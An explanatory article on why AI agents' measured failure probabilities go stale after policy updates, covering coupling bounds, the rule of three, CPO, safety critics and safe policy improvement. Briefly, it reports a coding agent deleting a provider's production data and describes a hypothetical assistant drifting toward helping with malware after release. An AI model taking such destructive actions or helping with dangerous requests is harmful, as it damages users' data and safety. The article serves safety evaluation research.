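# Risk estimates that go out of date when a learning agent's policy changes

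## What a failure probability measures, and why it belongs to one policy

A failure probability is the chance that an AI agent causes a defined harm while it works, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a coding assistant deleting a customer's data. Developers estimate it by running the agent many times and counting the failures. Developers, regulators and insurers then rely on this estimate when deciding whether the agent is safe enough to use. But the estimate describes how the agent behaved during the test, and many agents keep changing afterwards.

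The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot to write malware, and it refuses. They also find that it offers only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. It passes, and the developer releases it. But CodeBot keeps learning after release. Each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, its weights (the numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour) shift a little. Some programmers, most of them with honest reasons, complain when it refuses, and over thousands of exchanges the training makes CodeBot comply more often. Six months later, without any attack, CodeBot has different weights and helps with dangerous requests more readily, but the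 test report on file is still the one from before its release.

That report now contains a stale estimate, which is a failure probability that someone measured on one version of an agent and still relies on after the agent has changed. How much this matters depends on how far the true probability could have changed, and we need a few definitions to work that out.

### Policy, environment and run

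A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses actions based on what it observes. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, such as users, files, roads and other drivers. A run is one attempt at a task, in which the agent repeatedly observes and acts for up to T steps. The failure probability is the chance that an agent following a given policy in a given environment causes a defined harm within a run or a longer period of use.

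*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a paper on finding rare catastrophic failures, gives the failure probability as p = E[c(X, Z)]. Here X is the starting situation, Z is all other randomness in the run, c is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over X and Z. The simplest estimator samples starting situations, runs the agent from each and takes the share that fail. The value of c depends on the agent's policy, but the formula has no separate symbol for the policy because it concerns a single, fixed trained agent.

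The failure probability p is the chance that a run ends in harm. The probability of a single run is the chance of its starting situation, multiplied at every step by the chance that the policy picks the action taken and the chance that the environment responds as it did. Adding up these products over all the runs that end in harm gives p. Every term includes both policy and environment factors, so a change to either the policy or the environment can change p.

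A failure probability also depends on the agent's environment, as one real incident shows. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated its development databases from its production ones only after a coding agent had deleted production data. After the separation, the same agent issuing the same command in development should no longer reach the data that customers depend on. This lowered the chance of that harm without requiring any change to the policy.

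A failure probability also depends on the unit it covers, such as one run or many. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing in each run has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent runs.

### Three ways to change a policy

Further training is the most direct way to change a policy. The developer continues training and releases a later checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), or uses continual learning, where training continues while people use the system, as with CodeBot. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it means training a finished model on a data set that is usually small, often for a narrow purpose. With in-context adaptation, the weights stay the same, but the agent acts differently because of something it has read, such as a note it stored during an earlier job.

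If evaluators tested the agent with an empty memory, their estimate does not cover the same agent with six months of notes, because they sampled only runs that start with an empty memory. This is true even if in-context adaptation is described as leaving the policy unchanged, which is a consistent description, since the same rule still turns inputs into actions and only the inputs differ.

It is more convenient to count memory as part of the agent, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does in its survey of agents that update themselves. Its formal model gives the agent four components: the weights, the memory and context, the tools and skills, and the workflow rules that route work between steps or agents. The policy depends on all four. User requests, web pages, messages and files that the agent has not absorbed are part of the environment. A web page is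 therefore part of the environment while the agent reads it, but if the agent saves a summary that steers later jobs, the summary becomes part of the agent. Saving it is an update, which here means any change to the deployed policy, whether through its weights or through stored memory and context.

The routes differ in how easily a developer can undo them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an earlier checkpoint works, but it also erases everything the model has learned since.

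Restoring a checkpoint does not undo a change in the environment. A delivery robot may follow the same policy that evaluators tested and still fail more often because the pavements have iced over. A robot's body can also change independently of its software and surroundings. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a replaced gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that no software rollback restores. In practice, these changes tend to happen together. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that when task, environment and body change at once, it is hard to identify what needs adapting. Similarly, if accidents rise in the month when a company ships new software and winter begins, evaluators cannot tell from the accident count alone which change was responsible.

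*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes that developers record which safety checks they ran against which component versions, with a rule that marks the dependent checks as stale whenever a version changes. This would stop people from unknowingly quoting an outdated risk estimate, though it would not measure the new risk.

### What a clean test record supports

Serious failures are rare, so a safety test often ends with none even when the failure probability is above zero. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So with no failures in n runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is about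 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Doctors have long used this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular disaster. If an AI agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on its failure probability.

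This is a bound, not an estimate, because an agent with no risk at all would produce the same record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper 95% bounds, which people use to be conservative, can backfire when they are used in further predictions or decisions. For example, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* observes that the listed frequency can then be higher than the true one.

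Errors in the other direction are more worrying. The rule assumes independent runs, and 3,000 near-copies of one task provide much less information than 3,000 different tasks. It also assumes that the agent will face the same conditions in use as in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such conditions can matter. In its example, a dangerous task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten of its test attempts at each stage. If any failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support, at 97.5% confidence, the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

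Even this holds only if the agent's chance of success at each stage never exceeds what it was in the test, regardless of what has happened since or what the agent has in memory. The test cannot check that condition. The most obvious case where it could fail is an agent that learns between attempts.

### How far an update can move the number

Suppose evaluators recorded no failures under the old policy, and the developer then releases an update while the environment stays the same. Can the evaluators still conclude anything from the old record?

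There is, if one knows how different the two policies are. The usual measure is total variation distance. *MINT* (2026), a paper on learning from data that another policy produced, defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.90 in some state, the new one brakes with probability 0.89, and both otherwise drive on, the distance in that state is 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance over all states. (A state here includes everything the policy's choice depends on.)

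The derivation uses coupling, which treats the two policies as if they ran side by side from the same starting situation with the same random seed. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) took this technique from a 2002 proof by Sham Kakade and John Langford and used it for a discounted bound on reward during training.

1. In any one state, it is possible to arrange the random draws so that the two policies choose different actions with probability at most e.
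2. As long as they have chosen the same actions, the environment responds to both in the same way, so they reach the same next state and step 1 applies again.
3. The chance that they agree at all T steps is therefore at least (1 − e)^T. The chance that they part ways somewhere is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is never more than T × e.
4. If they never part ways, the two runs are identical, and either both fail or neither does. So the two failure probabilities can differ by at most the chance of parting ways.

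In short, the new failure probability lies within T × e of the old one.

If e = 0.0001 and T = 100, the new policy departs from the old in at most one decision in ten thousand, which most engineers would call a negligible update. T × e is 0.01, or 1%. Adding this to the 0.1% bound that the 3,000 clean runs supported gives a bound of about 1.1% for the new policy, eleven times as high. More testing of the old version would barely lower this bound, because the 1% would remain even after infinitely many clean runs. By the rule of three, about 275 clean runs of the new version would support a slightly lower bound than the 3,000 old runs do.

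The 1.1% is a worst case, not a forecast. The actual change in risk equals the chance that the runs diverge, multiplied by how much diverging changes the chance of failure. The bound sets that second factor to its maximum of 1, which assumes that every divergence turns a safe run into a failure. If only one divergence in a hundred did so, and none prevented a failure, the update would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.11%. But an update can come close to the worst case. If the old policy never issued a command to wipe the disk, and the new one issued it once in ten thousand decisions, the risk would rise by almost the full 1 percentage point.

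A policy change can also lower the failure probability. The bound applies in both directions, and developers release many updates to make an agent safer. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) followed 48 long histories of systems that repeatedly revised themselves. Eight were unsafe at some point, and three of those that had gone from correct to unsafe later recovered. One was correct at iteration 20, unsafe at 63, correct again at 68 and unsafe again at 93. A test result from iteration 20 would have greatly underestimated the risk at iteration 63, and a result from 63 would have overestimated it at 68.

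The bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. With the same e of 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps gives a bound of 10.1%, and at 10,000 steps T × e reaches 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The problem is worst for language models, because each token (a word or piece of a word) can count as a step. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same coupling argument, and in one of its examples the distance per token is 0.005, so T × e passes 1 after 200 tokens. The paper also computes a related, classical bound on training error, which grows with the square of the length. For a response of 4,096 tokens, that bound is as high as 1,677, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 1.

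Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) recounts, that a learner which errs with probability e per step can lose reward in proportion to e times the square of the run length. This is because after one mistake it may never recover, and so lose reward at every later step. A failure probability counts a failed run only once, however early the failure happens, so it can grow only in proportion to e times the run length.

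A more basic difficulty is that hardly anyone knows e, because it is a maximum over every state the agent could meet and averages do not reveal it. Li and colleagues prove this for a closely related measure by showing that two policies that differ sharply in one rare context and agree everywhere else can have an average difference close to zero. Useful updates also usually have a large e by design. If a developer retrains a coding agent to ask before deleting files instead of just deleting them, the distance between the old and new policies in those states is close to 1. The bound then allows any failure probability, even though the update is probably an improvement.

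The argument gives a somewhat tighter bound if it considers only the states that the agent reaches. Coupling counts a departure only while the two runs are still together, so a developer can add up the average differences between the policies along the old policy's runs instead of using the largest difference in any state. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) does the same for a fixed policy in a changing environment, and shows that the gap between the two sets of runs is at most the sum of the per-step differences. If both the policy and the environment change, the gap is at most the total of the two sums.

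Zhao and colleagues replay recorded runs to find where the changed agent would first act differently. The recorded outcome of a run still applies to the changed agent if it would have acted the same throughout and nothing else has changed. Once the agent would have acted differently, the log does not record what would have followed. The share of runs that match throughout cannot rise as runs get longer, because each extra step is another chance to differ.

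### Four responses

One of four ways developers and regulators can respond is to keep every update so close to the tested policy that the old estimate still gives an upper bound on the new risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests such a rule for systems that learn in use, with an automatic new evaluation if the system drifts too far from its tested state. That distance has to be measured in behaviour, however. *SafeAdapt* (2026) notes that common methods that only discourage the weights from drifting give no formal guarantee that the system stays safe.

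Testing the agent again gives an estimate for the policy that people will use, but it takes time and money at every update. A system that learns continuously may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer.

Some safeguards do not depend on the policy, such as a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe actions before they take effect. *SafeAdapt* notes that such a mechanism can guarantee safety even after unrestricted changes to the policy. The guarantee depends on the mechanism correctly identifying unsafe actions, and a change in the environment can make it identify them incorrectly.

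Or they can approve a range of changes in advance. The developer states what it may change, how it will check each new version, and what result would stop a release. An update within those limits then needs no new approval.

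## Constrained policy optimisation and safety critics

Keeping each update close to a policy that has already run is an established idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One training run can produce hundreds of policies, and each has to act before anyone can measure how often it fails. If the agent is a robot arm in a factory, failures during training have real consequences. Safe reinforcement learning therefore tries to use data from the current policy to estimate the risk of a policy that has never run.

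### Predicting the next policy's cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a training method, CPO, that makes this prediction before every update. The agent still tries to earn reward, but each step also has a cost, such as 1 in a forbidden area and 0 elsewhere. The developer sets a limit on the expected total cost of a run. Later costs count for less, because CPO multiplies a cost t steps ahead by g^t, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1.

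This expected cost usually differs from the failure probability. An agent that spends ten steps in the forbidden area has a cost of about 10, while a probability can't exceed 1. The two are equal only if a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and g equals 1. If only g is below 1, the expected cost is lower than the failure probability, because late failures add little to it. At g = 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds less than 0.01.

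The prediction works like this:

1. CPO estimates a cost advantage for each state and action. This is the expected future cost of taking that action once and then following the current policy, minus the expected future cost of following the current policy all along. If a delivery robot at a junction has an expected future cost of 0.20, and turning left would make it 0.25, then turning left has a cost advantage of 0.05. (The word comes from the theory of rewards. Here a positive advantage is bad.)
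2. An exact formula links the two policies. The new policy's expected cost equals the old policy's, plus the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions divided by 1 − g. But the average runs over the states that the new policy will visit, and nobody has data on those yet.
3. CPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead. It reweights the recorded actions by how much more or less often the new policy would choose them.
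4. This substitution causes an error, because policies that act differently end up in different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2ga/(1 − g)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies. Here a is the largest expected cost advantage, ignoring its sign, that the new policy's choices have in any state.
5. CPO then limits the distance. It accepts only policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one (another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) is at most d. These policies form the trust region. A standard inequality guarantees that their average total variation distance is at most the square root of d/2.

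Put together, these steps give the worst case after one update. If CPO's estimates are correct and it solves the update exactly, the new policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by at most

sqrt(2d) × g × a / (1 − g)².

### How much the bound allows

All the CPO experiments used d = 0.01. That permits an average distance of about 0.07 between the old and new policies, so they may differ in about seven decisions out of a hundred. At that rate, the T × e bound from the previous section exceeds 1 within 15 steps.

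Suppose also that a = 0.01, so that the new policy's choices change the expected future cost by at most 0.01 in any state. The allowance then depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor g | Rough horizon in steps, 1/(1 − g) | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 56 |

If the cost stands for a failure, it can never exceed 1, so an allowance of 14 does not usefully bound the probability of failure. An allowance of 0.13 is more useful because, with a limit of 0.05, it would guarantee that the discounted chance of failure stays below 0.18. But at g = 0.9 a failure 50 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.005, so this guarantee mostly covers the next ten or twenty steps.

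The allowance grows roughly with the square of the horizon because one departure can add cost at every later step, as with the lost reward in the previous section. The CPO experiments used g = 0.995, which gives an allowance of about 56 in this example, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

Shrinking the trust region reduces the allowance only slowly, because the allowance depends on the square root of d. To bring the allowance at g = 0.99 down to 0.01, d would have to fall to about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than the value used in the experiments. The developer also cannot know a before the update, because it depends on the policy the update produces.

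Achiam and colleagues were aware of this problem and also derived an update that keeps the cost within the limit by counting the worst-case error against the limit before choosing a step. They expected this update to take steps that were too small in practice, so CPO leaves the error out and relies on the trust region.

### What keeps CPO near its limit

In each round of training, the current policy collects a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps. CPO estimates costs and rewards from the batch, computes an update, and shortens it until the estimates meet the constraint. If the current policy is already over the limit and no permitted update would fix that, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. The new policy then collects its own batch.

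I think this last step does more for safety than the bound does. Every update triggers a reassessment, so each cost estimate has to hold for only one update. If an update overshoots, the next batch will usually show it before training continues. Reassessing this often is practical in a simulator, but much less so with a robot that breaks when it falls.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. In the other, which only the point mass and ant attempted, the agent collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The main baseline was a primal-dual method, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. The primal-dual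 method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one case, the ant roughly respected the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the penalty could not rise fast enough to keep it within the limit.

Fixed penalties did worse. In the circle task, the ant incurred very high constraint costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

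For most of these tasks, Achiam and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added its prediction to the cost. This extra margin made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Later methods relied much more on such predictions.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts the chance of future failure from a state and action under a given policy. It learns from recorded steps. If a step ends in failure, the training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's own current estimate for the next state and the policy's next action, multiplied by a discount factor. Training moves each estimate towards its target, and repeated training also raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to failure.

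The estimate depends on the policy because the policy chooses that next action. For a car approaching a bend at 60 km/h, the risk is low if the policy brakes in time and high if an update makes it brake later, even though the car, the road and the current action are the same. A critic's estimate, like a test result, therefore applies only to the policy it was made for.

A new policy may also choose actions that appear nowhere in the data, where the critic's risk estimates are unreliable. Training favours the actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 5%, and the critic independently rates each at 3% or 7% with equal probability. Its ratings are right on average. But if the policy always picks the action with the lower rating, the chosen action's average rating is 4%, although its true risk is still 5%. With ten such actions, the average rating falls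 to just over 3%.

Errors like this matter more for cost than for reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic's errors are harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's estimate has to be numerically accurate because the agent compares it with a fixed budget.

### Blocking the actions that the critic rates as risky

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) were worried about the opposite error, overestimating risk. A critic that learns from the whole training history may rate a careful action as dangerous because a clumsy early policy did something reckless straight afterwards.

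Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL) is a method that trains an agent in two phases. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or at low speed. In this phase the safety critic learns mainly from recent runs, in which the agent has avoided actions that the critic rated above a risk threshold. The agent then moves to a harder task and keeps learning, still avoiding actions above the threshold. If every action it samples is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest risk rating. The published algorithm updates the policy but not the critic in this second phase, so the agent relies on risk estimates from before its policy changed.

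The experiments used three simulated environments:

- A "drunk spider" had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route.
- A four-legged Minitaur robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. In a variant, its feet had 25% more friction in the second phase.
- A five-fingered robot hand learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it further without dropping it.

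The baselines were CPO, soft actor-critic (a standard method without a safety critic), and three methods that build caution into the estimate of reward. With SQRL, the spider fell in about 1% of cases while learning the second task, and the Minitaur fell in about 5%. The Minitaur fell about three times as often with soft actor-critic. In the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, though soft actor-critic performed the task better.

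SQRL comes with a theorem that every policy in the second phase has a discounted chance of failure below the threshold. It rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues make for the analysis but not for the experiments:

- After the first phase, the critic's estimates are exactly right.
- Any step that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The data from the first phase cover every state and action that the agent meets in the second.
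- Every safe state offers at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

The first and third assumptions exclude most of the problem of a changing policy. The second is less obvious but just as strong. A critic rates one action assuming that the old policy acts afterwards, but a new policy may take a slightly risky action at every step. With a threshold of 10%, ten actions in a row with a 9% risk each would all pass, and together they would cause a failure 61% of the time. The theorem avoids this case only because the second assumption rules out small risks altogether. A slippery floor with a 1% chance of a fall at each step would break that assumption.

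The discount factor weakens the result further. For the Minitaur, the discount factor was 0.7, the threshold was 0.1, and a run lasted up to 500 steps. If an action made a fall certain seven steps later, a perfect critic would rate it at 0.7^7, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the agent could still take it. The low fall rates are still evidence, but only about the three simulated tasks where they were measured, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

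### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to err towards caution. Their training rule adds a term that raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. If the policy behaves as it did in the data, the two effects cancel. The further the policy moves from that behaviour, where the critic has less evidence, the more the critic overestimates the risk.

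Before acting, the agent samples an action and checks whether the critic's rating exceeds a threshold. If it does, the agent samples again, up to 100 times. If every sample exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest rating. The threshold tightens when the agent has recently failed more often. Each policy update must also stay inside a trust region, as in CPO.

The five simulated tasks were steering a point agent around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and making a four-legged Laikago robot walk without falling. The baselines were an unconstrained method, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a method with an ensemble of 20 safety critics, and CPO. Bharadhwaj and colleagues plot the failure counts over four random seeds and summarise them as up to 50%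 lower than with earlier methods. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic reached that level much earlier.

Even with the permitted failure probability set to 0, there were "quite a few failures" early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. That is a good result for a simulated robot, but a real one might not survive that long.

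The main theorem bounds the new policy's failure probability by the permitted level, plus a sampling error, plus the same allowance as in CPO, minus a term for the critic's overestimate. A large enough overestimate cancels the allowance. With the paper's settings (d = 0.01 and g = 0.99) and its worst-case value of 2 for a, the critic would have to overestimate by more than 28, which is impossible because its output is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

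With a = 0.01 the required overestimate falls to 0.14, which is at least possible. But the main comparison permitted a failure probability of 0.03, and the threshold formula then allows only actions rated 0.0003 or less. A critic that overestimated by 0.14 would reject almost every action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that too much overestimation would bring the agent to a standstill. They therefore stop resampling after 100 attempts, and accept that the guarantee fails early in training.

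Another problem is that the paper defines the failure probability without discounting, but its theorem uses an inequality from CPO that applies to discounted cost. The difference can be large in a run of 500 steps.

According to a further theorem, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of training steps, so a hundred times more training leads to roughly ten times as many failures. The theorem requires the permitted failure probability to shrink over time, and its proof again depends on the overestimate exceeding the allowance.

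It is unclear how much the overestimation contributed to the results. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried three weights for the extra training term (0.05, 0.5 and 5) and found nearly the same performance with each. If overestimation were the main cause of the results, a hundredfold change in its weight should probably have made a visible difference.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Neither paper directly measured its critic's error. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured it for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a refined primal-dual method. During training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and compared the average true cost with the critic's estimate. In the simulated environments they checked, both methods consistently underestimated the cost. This is consistent with the underestimation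 caused by picking the lowest of several noisy ratings. It does not contradict the worry about overly pessimistic critics, because that worry concerned data from old and reckless policies.

The errors coincided with real violations. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, CPO exceeded its cost limit of 25. Training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the bias but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues got closer to the true cost by storing recent unsafe states and adding an extra cost whenever the agent comes near one. They adjust this extra cost by comparing the critic with fresh runs of the current policy, so their correction also depends on new measurements.

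They also tried adding a fixed amount to every estimate instead, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so a larger overestimate is not always safer. This counts against the simple view that any pessimism helps, but it does not refute the conservative critic, which adds more in some places than in others.

Checking a critic in this way takes many episodes. By the rule of three, even 1,000 episodes without a failure only support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, and the developer would need to run new ones after the next update.

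Deliberately pessimistic cost estimates remain popular. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions for agents that learn only from recorded data, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper bound from an ensemble of critics. The weakness early in training also remains. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) use estimated cost to limit exploration, but acknowledge that this does not control cost effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early on. *ProSh* (2025) adds a shield that restricts the agent's actions and gives a bound that holds throughout training, but the bound also depends on a critic's error.

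CPO's advantage over primal-dual methods has held up better. In the experiments of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO stayed safe during training, while a primal-dual method violated its constraints significantly. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and logistics problems, places CPO among the most stable methods, although no method was best at both earning reward and respecting constraints. The CPO bound also remains in use. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates it, and Gao and colleagues build on it. However, CPO has not stayed near its limit at every update in harder tasks, as had been hoped.

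Newer benchmarks make such lapses easier to see. *CSPO* (2026) introduces measures of how often an agent breaks its constraints during training and how quickly it returns to safety. *CRAX* (2026) reports the average overshoot during training as a share of the cost budget. In its Humanoid Velocity task, where a simulated humanoid has to keep to a speed limit, every method met the limit at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. Testing only the finished policies would have missed these violations. P3O's overshoot averaged more than the entire budget.

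## Testing a new policy before it replaces the deployed one

With CPO, developers discover a bad update only once the new policy is acting, but a hospital that adjusts insulin doses needs to know beforehand. Safe policy improvement methods address this problem by testing a candidate policy against the baseline, the policy now in use. The candidate replaces the baseline only if data show, at a confidence level the developer has chosen, that it is no worse.

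As with CPO, the data usually come from the old policy, because the new one has not run yet.

### Reweighting old runs

Importance sampling uses recorded runs of one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer through a car park or by a longer route. The baseline policy chooses the car park 40% of the time, and the candidate policy would choose it 20% of the time. In 1,000 recorded runs, the baseline had 20 collisions in 400 trips through the car park and 6 in 600 trips by the longer route. That is 26 collisions in total, so the baseline's failure probability is about 2.6%.

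The candidate would use the car park half as often, so each collision there gets a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. It would go the long way more often, so each collision there gets a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The weighted total is 10 + 8 = 18 collisions in 1,000 runs, so the developer can estimate the candidate's collision rate at 1.8% without letting it drive.

If a run contains many decisions, its weight is the product of one such ratio per decision. The environment's probabilities cancel out, so the developer only needs to know how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action.

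### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete method on this idea. They give each run a score between 0 and 1, and a policy's performance is its average score. The method has four steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the recorded runs for choosing a candidate and keeps the rest for testing.
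2. On the first part, it searches for the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
3. On the second part, it computes the candidate's weighted scores and a lower confidence bound. This bound exceeds the candidate's true performance with a probability of at most δ, which was 5% in the experiments.
4. If the bound is at least as high as the baseline's performance, the candidate takes over. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays.

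With the split, the developer uses the test data on only one of the many policies the search tries. If the developer instead tested two bad candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the chance of a mistake could rise from 5% to 10%. A search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that looked good by luck.

The test is hard to pass. In the robot example, a run scores 1 if it has no collision and 0 otherwise. The baseline's performance is 0.974, and the estimate for the candidate is 0.982. With 1,000 test runs, a standard calculation gives the candidate a lower bound of about 0.96, so the robot keeps the old policy even though the new one is better. At the same collision rate, the candidate would need about 7,900 test runs to pass. "No Solution Found" therefore often means only that there is too little data.

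Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but needs the most data. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted scores follows a bell curve. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the recorded scores 2,000 times. The t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds, but their true error rates can exceed δ.

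They tested the method on a small grid maze, the standard simulated task Mountain Car, and choosing advertisements using real data from a large company. In Mountain Car, the method found a safe improvement with 900 runs when it used the concentration inequality, or 400 with a more careful search, and with as few as 50 when it used the bootstrap. It wrongly accepted a worse policy in under 0.6% of Mountain Car cases and never in the other two tasks, although the setting allowed 5%. Mistakes in these tasks could not hurt anyone, so the results mainly show that the statistics work.

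If the candidate does something that the baseline never did, the log contains no such runs for importance sampling to reweight. Thomas and colleagues note that the estimate is then too low. An underestimate is cautious when measuring performance, as in advertising, but an underestimate of the failure probability makes the candidate look safer than it is. If the log contains no failures, the weighted failure estimate is zero for every candidate. A developer can avoid this by estimating the chance of a safe run instead, because anything missing from the log then lowers the candidate's estimated safety.

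### Why long runs break the method

The weights average 1 however long the run is, but each decision multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the weights spread out quickly. In the robot example, the mean squared weight is 0.4 × 0.5² + 0.6 × 1.33², or about 1.17, for one decision, and about 1.17^T for T independent decisions of this kind. A common rule of thumb estimates how many runs of the candidate itself would be equally informative by dividing the number of recorded runs by the mean squared weight.

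| Decisions per run | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 recorded runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 857 runs |
| 10 | 4.7 | 214 runs |
| 20 | 22 | 46 runs |
| 50 | 2,200 | less than one run |
| 100 | 5 million | almost nothing |

At 100 decisions, a typical weight is about 0.00003, while the largest possible is about 3 trillion. The average over 1,000 runs is therefore nearly always close to zero, so even an excellent candidate fails the test.

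Smaller updates help, which is another argument for trust regions. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 51% of the time, the mean squared weight after 1,000 decisions is only about 1.5. But the kind of change also matters. Raising an action's probability from 0.01% to 1% shifts about as much probability, yet the mean squared weight exceeds 900 after just ten such decisions, because the old policy almost never took that action. Rare actions like this are often the ones a safety test is meant to check.

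The same problem arises beyond this example. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of an importance sampling estimate can double with every extra step. A popular variant, weighted importance sampling, can also need exponentially many runs. Another variant weights each reward only by the decisions made before it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this does not always reduce the variance. For language models, where each token is a decision, *VESPO* (2026) calls plain importance sampling impractical.

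One alternative is to reweight visits to each combination of state and action instead of whole runs. This avoids the long product of probability ratios, but as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out, the estimate can still be imprecise if the new policy often visits combinations that the old one rarely visited. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) instead proposes keeping the baseline policy's behaviour wherever there is little data.

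Language model developers can often avoid reweighting because they can have a candidate answer test prompts without showing users the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept the split between choosing and testing but tested harm instead of reward. A separate model scores how harmful each answer is, and the candidate passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm stays below a threshold. In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but by the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure support an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

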